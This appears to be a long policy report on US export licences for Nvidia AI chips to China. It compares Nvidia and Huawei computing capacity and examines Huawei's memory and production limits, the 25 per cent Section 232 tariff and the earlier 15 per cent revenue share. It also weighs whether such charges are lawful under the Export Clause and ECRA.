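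The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 8 bits and nearly 7 times as fast at 4 bits, a format that the Hopper chips do not support. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, close to McGuire's earlier forecast of 17 times. Nvidia's software also lets its chips run closer to their theoretical speed, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, may be less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations noticed this in Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI's production totals also imply it, since they are consistent only if a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100. The 910C contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites, but Huawei has to make the 950 mostly with Chinese suppliers.

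### Why the H20 runs models better than it trains them

A language model first processes the user's whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the chip can apply each weight to all the prompt's tokens at once, while memory bandwidth usually limits decoding.

For the earlier model with 70 billion one-byte weights, each new token requires 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights but only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one user, so its slow arithmetic hardly slows it down.

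With more users, the chip still reads the weights once for all of them, but it does the arithmetic separately for each. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading at 37 users on an H20 and at about 206 on an H200.

| Chip | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second in total, 200 users | Time to read a 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 57 | 2,100 | 4.7 seconds |
| H200 | 69 | 13,700 | 0.7 seconds |
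| B300 | 114 | 22,900 | 0.3 seconds |
| Ascend 950DT | 57 | 7,100 | 1.4 seconds |
| Ascend 950PR | 23 | 4,600 | 1.4 seconds |

At the theoretical limits, an H20 is 83 per cent as fast as an H200 when serving one user, but produces less than a sixth as much when serving 200. Real systems fall between these two figures, partly because the chip also stores a record of each conversation and has to read it separately for every user. Long conversations therefore favour chips with fast memory.

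Training, like prefill, is limited by arithmetic, which is why it takes nearly seven H20s to replace one H200.

Huawei has designed its products around these two stages. The 950PR, which has slow memory, is for prefill. Huawei saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which is better at decoding.

### What the licensed H200s would add

To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,832. For the H200s that BIS licensed by May 2026:

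580,000 × 15,832 = 9.18 billion TPP

9.18 billion ÷ 15,832 = 580,000 H100 equivalents

Each H200 counts as one H100 equivalent because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. The same number of H20s would equal the computing power of only about 87,000 H100s, and the same number of B300s would equal about 1.3 million. The other roughly 300,000 licensed chips would add almost 400,000 H100 equivalents if they were all AMD MI325Xs, but far fewer if they were the slower MI308s.

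China's existing stock is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The 90 per cent range for the smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could easily be off by several hundred thousand.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of ChinaTalk newsletter articles, gives a higher estimate. Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and computing rented from Western cloud companies, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work, and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague already knew the first answer and admitted to a lot of guesswork.

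The next table compares the H200s with these estimates. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales in the two quarters to October implies that it had sold between 70,000 and 135,000 chips, at $25,000 to $35,000 each.

| Compared with | H100 equivalents | All 580,000 licensed H200s | The 70,000–135,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 2 million | 29% | 4–7% |
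| China's stock and rented computing (ChinaTalk) | 2.7 million | 21% | 3–5% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 66% | 8–15% |
| Colossus 2, the largest American data centre | about 1.2 million | 50% | 6–12% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 23 million | 2.5% | 0.3–0.6% |

The figure for Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the capacity of a large Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100 equivalents, based on evidence that includes satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment. Nvidia's sales of H200s to China therefore amount to one or two times Horinger's capacity.

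Some of those chips may not be running. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. If there were five such companies, they would have received 50,000 chips in total, or 2.5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the stock would grow by about 30 per cent.

The percentages also shrink over time. Huawei's 2026 output alone would raise Epoch AI's figure from 2 million to nearly 2.9 million by the end of the year, and the licensed H200s would then add about 20 per cent to that total.

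### Whether that is a lot

The licensed H200s equal about nine days of Nvidia's production and two-thirds of Huawei's annual production. Supporters and opponents of the sales can therefore each cite a figure that supports their position, and the right comparison depends on which risk one is worried about.

The H200 sales matter moderately to America's overall lead in computing power. Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Adding all the licensed H200s to Huawei's output would cut that ratio to about 16, while adding only those sold would cut it to 23 or 24. The Institute for Progress estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. The range is wide mainly because Blackwell chips look much better at 4-bit precision than at 8-bit.

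The lead in accumulated chips is narrower. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to customs and production data collected by Epoch AI. The United States has therefore received about seven times as much as China, which is much closer to the ten times that Dwarkesh Patel cited than to Jensen Huang's claim that the United States had 100 times as much as anywhere else. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, China already has about a seventh of American computing power. Moolenaar's committee proposed a cap of 10 per cent, so its policy would allow no more sales for now.

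The licensed quantities look large if the concern is what one Chinese company could build. BIS approved 150,000 H200s for Tencent, nearly twice the capacity of Horinger. With those chips, Tencent could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in less than a day if the work had split perfectly among them. It would still have been far behind Google DeepMind, which had an estimated 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

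H100 equivalents also understate how useful the H200 is for running models, because they leave out memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, an H200 is worth 1.4 H100s, so 580,000 licensed H200s are worth about 830,000 H100s. At 141 gigabytes each, they also hold about 82 million gigabytes of the fast memory that China has trouble making. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that Chinese factories will supply Huawei with enough of this memory to put about 23 million gigabytes in finished chips in 2026. Licensed sales on that scale would bring in more than three times as much.

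### What the chips cost American buyers

Nvidia's production decisions give some support to Carson's argument that exports leave fewer chips for Americans. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. During the pause it moved capacity to its Vera Rubin chips for American customers, so the H200s had been using capacity that Americans wanted.

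A B300 uses about twice as much high-bandwidth memory as an H200. If memory limits Nvidia's production, making 580,000 H200s for China could mean about 284,000 fewer B300s for other customers, equivalent to roughly 650,000 H100s. America's lead would then shrink both because China gained computing capacity and because other customers lost it. This calculation assumes that Nvidia could have obtained the same memory for B300s and had everything else needed to build them.

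### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which agrees with what Huawei itself reportedly expects to ship. Epoch AI reached its figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity;
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025;
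- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with memory smuggled in during 2026.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that memory in 2026. Chips that depend on foreign memory provide more than 40 per cent of Huawei's computing output this year, so Huawei has to replace much of that output to keep its total from falling.

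Most of the replacement memory will have to come from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, also want CXMT's memory.

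Processor dies are also a problem, because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of dies work at 137 square millimetres, but only 12 per cent at 800. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with about 35 per cent of dies the size of the 950's. These are not SMIC's real yields, but they suggest why Huawei settled for a smaller die.

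Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for 2026, or roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100s when converted by 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's figure would be about 120,000 H100s if it included only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The main uncertainty is how much smuggled, stockpiled or slower memory Huawei can use. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative because it is inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

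ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* reports that Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. The production figures support neither claim. Huawei does better at building large systems. It planned to ship a system connecting 8,192 chips in late 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the chips work together.

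### Whether licensed sales take orders from Huawei

The Institute for Progress argues that American chip sales add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese chips, because Huawei sells every chip it can make and so loses few sales to competitors. The institute also says Beijing can guarantee orders for Chinese chips by telling companies and public bodies what to buy.

The evidence for 2026 mostly supports this. Memory supply limited Huawei's output, and more customers could not have increased that supply within the year. Chinese buyers were also paying high prices for H200s. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university purchase in October listed two at 437,350 yuan each (about $67,000), around twice the assumed export price. Buyers might pay that because they prefer Nvidia's software, or because Beijing lets in so few H200s, but they would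 be less likely to if good Chinese chips were plentiful.

China in 2026 looked like the hypothetical country in the earlier example that wanted 100 units and could make only 60. Huang's description of a market that Huawei could supply by itself may become true later. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. Licensed sales could then take substantial business from Huawei, whereas in 2026 they mainly gave China more computing power.

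The same figures give a rough estimate of Nvidia's market share in 2026. The H200s it sold account for 7 to 13 per cent of the combined computing power of those chips and Huawei's output. If all the licensed H200s had arrived, Nvidia's share would have been about 40 per cent. These percentages leave out other Chinese chipmakers, AMD, smuggled chips and Nvidia's less powerful cards, so Nvidia's true share of everything Chinese companies bought could be quite different. They still suggest that its share rose from Huang's "zero" in October 2025 to a small one a year later.

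### Do Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software?

Lutnick and Huang argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA. If they are right, developers are likely to find it hard to leave Nvidia and to put off leaving as long as they can buy its chips.

Switching away from Nvidia has been hard, at least for training. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of them trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's software, CANN, appeared in 2018 and is still far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. These difficulties suggest that better software would let Chinese developers do more with the Chinese chips they already have, although those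 who met at Tsinghua in January complained about a lack of chips.

Running models on Chinese chips is easier than training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a later claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. That many chips would have the computing power of perhaps 25,000 to 40,000 H100s, depending on the chip. If the claim is true, large-scale training without Nvidia is possible, though it may still cost more.

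Huawei is also making it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. It has published much of CANN's code, connected its chips to PyTorch and other widely used programming tools, and designed the Ascend 950 to support the style of programming that CUDA is based on. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips run more of their work on Ascends, find the faults and help Huawei fix them. This is essentially Huang's argument, and the best evidence that refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China helps Huawei.

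Sales would not necessarily stop this. Huawei released CANN four years before the first AI chip controls, when Chinese companies could buy any chip Nvidia made. Also, if Beijing keeps to its reported plan of using foreign chips for training and Chinese ones for inference, Huawei will gain plenty of experience running models no matter how many H200s Washington licenses. The software argument is stronger for training, where developers still prefer Nvidia, but training is also the use for which the H200 is far better than the H20.

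### Two governments' restrictions at once

For most of the period since August 2025, Washington was willing to license some chips for China, while Beijing was discouraging or blocking their import. Many Chinese companies turned to Huawei while Nvidia could legally sell them an American chip but Chinese customs would not let it in. Huawei's growth in 2026 therefore does not show that US refusals to license chips sped it up.

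Supporters of sales can reply that Washington caused Beijing's policy by halting the H20 in April 2025, and that Chinese officials would have worried less about depending on a reliable supplier. The order of events fits both that explanation and Pottinger's view that Beijing had long wanted to replace foreign chips and acted once Huawei had chips to sell. Between mid-April and July 2025, Washington refused sales and Beijing had not yet publicly turned against the H20. Three months is too short to measure any effect on factories that take years to build, and Washington was refusing the faster chips throughout.

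Refusing to sell finished chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make. CXMT's rapid expansion is probably a response to the restrictions on memory, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States sold more H200s. Licensing finished chips while still refusing the memory and machines would put the most pressure on Huawei, but it would also give Chinese AI developers the most computing power in the meantime.

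## How the revenue shares work and who pays them

The Trump administration's 25 per cent charge on H200 sales to China is a tariff that an importer pays when a chip enters the United States on its way to China. Its 15 per cent charge on H20 and MI308 sales to China never became a rule. News reports nevertheless often describe both charges as revenue shares.

### The 15 per cent share of August 2025

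President Trump described the first deal to reporters on 11 August 2025. He said he had asked Huang for 20 per cent in return for letting Nvidia sell the H20, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. AMD was to pay the same on the MI308. The next day the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that month that officials expected the government to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue, but it never described this as a debt. It warned that such a charge could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors who didn't have to pay.

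Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said in an interview under oath on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia had refused to pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", as quoted by Gooding in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Congress released the interview five days later with the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Nvidia shipped few H20s under the new licences and paid nothing on them. A 15 per cent share of the roughly $50 million of H20s it sold in the quarter to October 2025 would have been about $7.5 million.

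AMD had more money at stake, since 15 per cent of its MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 would have been about $58.5 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in early December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay. It is unclear whether AMD did, and Teter spoke only for Nvidia.

Cameron (2026) writes in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that both companies agreed to the 15 per cent. Huang may have told the President that Nvidia agreed, but the company didn't act on it. Without a regulation, there was also no official answer to questions such as which agency would collect the money and whether "revenue" meant the price before or after discounts.

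### The 25 per cent tariff of January 2026

For the H200, the administration used an import tariff as the legal form of the revenue share. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President tax or restrict imports that threaten national security, once the Commerce Department has investigated them. Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 on 14 January 2026, imposing a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of AI chips and some products containing them. The tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as BIS's new licensing rule for the H200.

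The United States can use an import tariff to charge for chip exports to China because its licensing rule favours only chips that ship from the United States after testing there. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia could otherwise fly them straight to Shenzhen. An H200 for Tencent therefore travels from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then goes on to China under a BIS licence. An H200 for a German customer can go directly from Taiwan without incurring the tariff.

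Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim almost all the duty they paid, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out; otherwise the tariff would have raised very little. The scheme also relies on the chips formally entering the country, because importers normally owe no duty on goods shipped abroad directly from a foreign-trade zone, a site that customs law treats as outside US customs territory.

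The importer of record owes the 25 per cent tariff. That could be Nvidia, or a server maker or distributor that brings the chips in. Economically, the tariff works much like a tax on exports to China. Huang described it to Congress as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, BigGo Finance reports, but testing a sample of chips can hardly cost thousands of dollars for each chip in the shipment.

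### Two bands for two chips

Under the proclamation, the tariff applies to a chip only if its TPP and memory bandwidth both fall within the same band.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | more than 14,000, less than 17,500 | more than 4,500, less than 5,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Upper band | more than 20,800, less than 21,100 | more than 5,800, less than 6,200 |
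| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |

The upper band is only 300 points of TPP wide, so its drafters evidently had AMD's MI325X in mind. Most other AI chips fall outside both bands. The B200 is too fast for either and the H20 is too slow. The H100 is within the licensing rule's limits, but nothing is due on it because its memory is too slow. A version of the H200 with its memory slowed to 4,500 GB/s would also fall outside the bands, but the licensing rule's cap would allow few exports of a new model.

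The proclamation exempts chips imported for:

- data centres in the United States;
- repairs or replacements carried out in the United States;
- research and development in the United States;
- start-ups;
- consumer products outside data centres;
- civil industrial uses outside data centres;
- the American public sector;
- other uses that the Commerce Secretary finds would strengthen the American technology supply chain or domestic chip manufacturing.

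These exemptions cover nearly every reason to import an H200 except re-exporting it. For example, an American cloud company can import 100,000 H200s for a data centre in Texas and owe nothing under the proclamation.

### Fifty per cent, then fifteen, then twenty-five

Members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December 2026 and published the transcript on 4 December with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Huang about the 50 per cent figure. "President Trump started at 50 percent, and I thought 50 percent was too high", Huang said, as quoted by Cameron. Huang suggested 15 per cent, and accepted when Trump decided on 25. Meeks emphasised these answers, but the two Republican chairmen left the exchange out of the thirteen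 highlights they listed with the transcript.

Teter remembered the bargaining a little differently. He said the President had been "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 per cent, and that Huang's role was to explain the effect on the business. Teter was probably describing a White House meeting on 3 December 2025, since he said he had spoken to Trump only once as general counsel (Evans 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Trump could have named 50 per cent to Huang on another occasion. Neither account describes anyone basing the rate on an estimate of the harm the chips might do.

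Huang told Congress that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a share of its revenue, which is consistent with Teter's account of the H20. He also said Nvidia would comply with such a charge if it followed proper procedures and applied to the whole industry, not to a single chip or company. A tariff with one band for Nvidia's chip and another for AMD's barely meets those conditions.

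### What the charge does to a $30,000 chip

Suppose that Nvidia sells an H200 in China for $30,000 and that it costs $7,500 to make. Both figures are assumptions. The price is the middle of the range used earlier, and the cost gives a gross margin of 75 per cent, close to the 74.8 per cent that secwatch.observer lists for the whole company in the quarter to October 2026. Without any charge Nvidia would keep $22,500 a chip. With one:

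Amount kept = price − unit cost − (rate × value charged)

A true revenue share applies to the sale price, while a tariff applies to the value declared to customs, which may be much lower. US customs law usually starts from the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia buys finished chips from its Taiwanese suppliers and imports them itself, that price may be close to the cost of making them. The law adds the value of design work done abroad, but not of design work done in the United States, where Nvidia is based. The table shows the two extremes.

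| Rate | Charge on the $30,000 price | Nvidia keeps | Charge on the $7,500 cost | Nvidia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $4,500 | $18,000 (60%) | $1,125 | $21,375 (71%) |
| 25% | $7,500 | $15,000 (50%) | $1,875 | $20,625 (69%) |
| 50% | $15,000 | $7,500 (25%) | $3,750 | $18,750 (63%) |

The percentages in brackets are Nvidia's gross margins after the charge. The declared value matters more than the rate. A 50 per cent tariff on a chip's production cost would leave Nvidia better off than a 15 per cent share of its price. If importers declare something near the production cost, the government receives only about 6 per cent of what the Chinese customer pays, rather than the 25 per cent Trump announced. Customs entries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the actual share.

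In the example, Nvidia would still make a profit at 50 per cent, even with the charge on the full price, although Huang told Meeks that this would be very difficult. Nvidia would have $7,500 a chip to cover research, staff and other running costs. It expects those costs to be about 8 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to January 2027, or roughly $2,500 on a $30,000 chip. Its profit would disappear only if an H200 cost around $12,500 to make. That is possible because fast memory is scarce, but it would make the H200 far less profitable than Nvidia's average product.

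Nvidia can also try to pass the charge on. To keep its $22,500 under a share of the full price, it would have to charge:

New price = $30,000 ÷ (1 − rate)

At 15 per cent the new price is about $35,300, at 25 per cent it is $40,000, and at 50 per cent it is $60,000. The price rises by a larger percentage than the rate because the government also takes its share of the increase. If customs values the chip at its cost, Nvidia needs to add only $1,875 to cover a 25 per cent tariff.

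### An estimate of the money raised

If the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October were all H200s, and importers declared the full sale price, the tariff on them came to $600 million. If importers declared a quarter of that, as in the example, it came to $150 million. The smaller H200 sales of the previous quarter would add at most $250 million.

These estimates could be too high, because some of the Hopper chips may have been H20s, which owe no tariff. They could also be too low, because the tariff is due on import even if no one in China takes delivery. If about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, and all of them had come through American customs, importers would have owed at least $1.1 billion at the low valuation and $4.5 billion at the high one, while a revenue share would have raised nothing until Nvidia sold the chips.

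### Payment for a security cost

Economists have a standard argument for taxing activities, such as pollution, that harm people who have no say in them. A tax equal to the harm makes sellers take it into account, so sales go ahead only when they are worth more than the damage. If an H200 in China makes Americans a little less safe, a charge on it could have the same effect.

The 25 per cent tariff fits this argument badly, because it depends on the chip's value rather than its computing power. At the rough prices given earlier, a tariff on the full price of an H200 comes to $7,500 for the computing power of one H100. A B300 at $40,000 has the power of 2.3 H100s, so its tariff comes to only about $4,300 per H100 of computing power. The charge per unit of computing power would therefore be lowest on the chips that worry opponents most. The problem is more than hypothetical, since Huang said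 Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 per cent on Blackwell sales too. A charge per unit of TPP would make more sense.

The money also has to make up for the harm in some way, but the tariff goes to the Treasury's general funds, and nothing in the proclamation reserves it for enforcing the controls. Some harms are also hard to put a price on. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said of the 15 per cent deal that "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". He has a point if a sale would help the Chinese armed forces, because a payment of $7,500 does not make it safe. The security argument gives no reason to charge for a harmless sale.

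### Who bears the cost

The charge is easier to defend if China pays it. At the prices Chinese buyers were paying for H200s in October 2026, Nvidia or its distributors could have added the tariff and still found customers. Because Beijing was limiting imports, a higher price would mostly have moved money from resellers to the Treasury and had little effect on how many H200s reached China.

That changes if Beijing lifts its limits and Huawei can meet more of the demand. Two of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs together match an H200's arithmetic speed and cost about $40,000, the same as one H200 if Nvidia passes on the full 25 per cent. The H200 would still have better software and faster memory, but it would no longer be cheaper, and at 50 per cent it would cost half as much again. The administration licensed the H200 partly to take customers from Huawei, and a high charge makes that harder. It also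 helps smugglers, who pay no tariff.

If Nvidia absorbs the cost instead, the charge takes up to a third of the gross profit on each chip, which weakens the argument that sales to China pay for American research. Nvidia would still want to sell. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and put the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. Once Nvidia has made a chip that nobody else wants, the production cost is already spent, so selling the chip for even half the price is better than writing it off.

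### The government's interest in saying yes

The government earns nothing when it refuses a licence, and its financial incentive to approve sales grows as the controls loosen. If BIS approves 580,000 H200s and importers bring them all in, the Treasury collects between $1.1 billion and $4.4 billion, depending on the declared value, which is very little beside federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion a year. At Huang's figure of $100 billion a year, a 25 per cent share would be $25 billion, but much of that would have to come from chips faster than the H200.

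It also affects the conditions attached to a licence. Evans reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted one set of terms for H200 licences, and that Teter collected suggestions from Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed them to the government. Teter said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. A condition that puts off buyers reduces Nvidia's sales and, under the tariff, the government's revenue.

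Teter testified that the administration wanted the H200 to bring in more money for the Treasury, which is some evidence that officials considered revenue. The testimony doesn't fully support Meeks's conclusion that the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale", since Teter also said that Huang had pushed for the sales because he wanted to compete with Huawei, and no public evidence shows that BIS approved a particular licence to collect the tariff. BIS doesn't keep the proceeds, so its staff don't need to approve sales to protect their budget. The President, however, negotiated the rate himself and can claim credit for the total revenue.

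Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, telling the New York Post in early December 2026, "maybe I should do it". Because a shareholder profits from all of a company's sales, a stake would also give the government a financial interest in Nvidia's exports to Malaysia and Singapore, for which BIS has just begun to require licences.

### Other exporters

Within days of the August 2025 deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that other industries might see similar arrangements. Many of those industries could less easily afford to pay than Nvidia. If the government takes 25 per cent of revenue, a company whose costs are 80 per cent of its price loses money on every sale unless it can raise prices. Exporters also have trouble planning when a conversation with the President can cut the rate from 50 per cent to 25.

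The tariff is a narrower precedent than the revenue share because it works only on goods that a company makes abroad and has to bring through the United States before selling them elsewhere. It would not apply to jet engines that an American factory sends to China, or to a future AI chip made entirely in Arizona. To charge those exporters, the government would need something closer to the 15 per cent revenue share, which Nvidia declined to pay.

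## Whether the government may charge for an export licence

Nvidia refused to pay the 15 per cent share because it considered the charge illegal. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that both the Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bar fees on exports, according to Bardella (2026), who summarises his testimony in *THE AGENDA*. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this view, but former export control officials raised the same doubts when President Trump announced the deal. The legality of the 25 per cent tariff is harder to judge, because the administration collects it under a law that allows import duties.

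### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Southern states depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and feared that a Congress with a Northern majority would tax those exports. The ban was one of the concessions that secured their agreement to the Constitution. The clause also limits the President, because he can tax only under laws that Congress passes.

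The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996). IBM shipped American-made products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured them with foreign insurers. A federal tax applied to premiums paid to foreign insurers, whether or not the insured goods were exports. IBM paid the tax and sued for a refund. The government argued that exporters should have to pay a tax that applies to everyone alike. The Court held, six to two, that Congress cannot tax goods on their way out of the country, even through a general tax.

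Under older cases, the government may tax goods at the factory before they are shipped, as it did with cheese made for export, and it may tax an exporter's net income like anyone else's. But it may not tax the documents and services that exporting requires. The Court struck down taxes on bills of lading (carriers' receipts for cargo), ship charters and insurance for the voyage because each was in effect a tax on the goods. An export licence resembles a bill of lading in that an H20 cannot lawfully go to China without it.

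The government may still charge exporters for a service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), it defended a harbour maintenance tax of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value as such a charge. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because a cargo's value does not reliably indicate how much a ship uses a port.

The Court contrasted the harbour tax with a charge it had upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco for export was exempt from a domestic tax, and exporters paid 25 cents per package for a stamp meant to prevent fraud. The charge did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in the package, and it was not excessive compared with the cost of running the exemption.

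A charge set as a percentage of chip sales fails this test badly. On a $30,000 chip, the harbour tax would have been $37.50, while a 25 per cent charge on the full price is $7,500, or 200 times as much. Reviewing an application does not take twice as much work because the chips are twice as expensive. Jensen Huang has described the H200 charge as a fee for inspecting the technology, but an independent laboratory does the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (23 March 2026) reports that the administration does not appear to have defended the tariff as a fee for a service.

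The government had a better answer for the H20. The Export Clause protects only goods that leave the United States, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A chip flown from there to Shenzhen still needs an American licence, but it is not exported from any American state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the 15 per cent deal, accepted that this would weaken the constitutional case. The constitutional objection to the 15 per cent share is therefore strong only for chips that pass through the United States.

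### ECRA's ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bans fees for export licence applications, whichever route a chip takes. Section 4815(c) of title 50 of the US Code forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. Congress could have allowed a fee, as it does when it lets the State Department charge arms exporters for registration.

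The government's best reply is that, under the 15 per cent deal, a company would have owed money only after selling chips, when the submission, processing and consideration of its application were over. The context gives this reading some support. In the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing website, the ban comes just after a passage urging officials to decide applications within about 30 days, so Congress may have been thinking of ordinary filing charges.

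Opponents can point to the words "in connection with". If officials will approve a licence only for a company that has promised to pay, the payment is connected with their consideration of the application, whenever it is due. Otherwise BIS could avoid the ban by replacing a $500 filing fee with a $500 charge the day after approval. This seems the better reading for a payment that the President demanded in exchange for licences, but the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the provision.

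A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell out the 15 per cent share as a condition. That omission helps the government deny that it charged a fee for the licences, but it also left the government with nothing to enforce.

### Receiving and spending the money

If Nvidia had paid anyway, the government would have had difficulty justifying the payment under other laws. A general law from 1952 lets federal agencies charge for services, but they must issue regulations first, and the law does not override specific bans such as ECRA's. The Commerce Secretary may accept gifts that help the department's work, but a payment made to get a licence is hard to describe as a gift.

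Officials who receive money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury, and the Constitution forbids spending it unless Congress has appropriated it. Without permission from Congress, the Commerce Department could not have used the 15 per cent to hire export inspectors, and the President could not have used it for a project of his choice. The tariff avoids most of these difficulties because customs officers have clear authority to collect lawful import duties, which go to the Treasury like other revenue.

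### Consent, contract and the President's powers

Defenders of the 15 per cent share can call it voluntary, since the Constitution does not stop a company from giving the government money. A former export control official quoted by Reason (2025) called the deals "bribery or blackmail, or both". The evidence that Nvidia consented to the H200 fee is also mixed. Huang testified that he accepted 25 per cent, but Teter said Huang had told Trump a fee that high would make sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter, so Huang may have been bargaining when he told Trump this.

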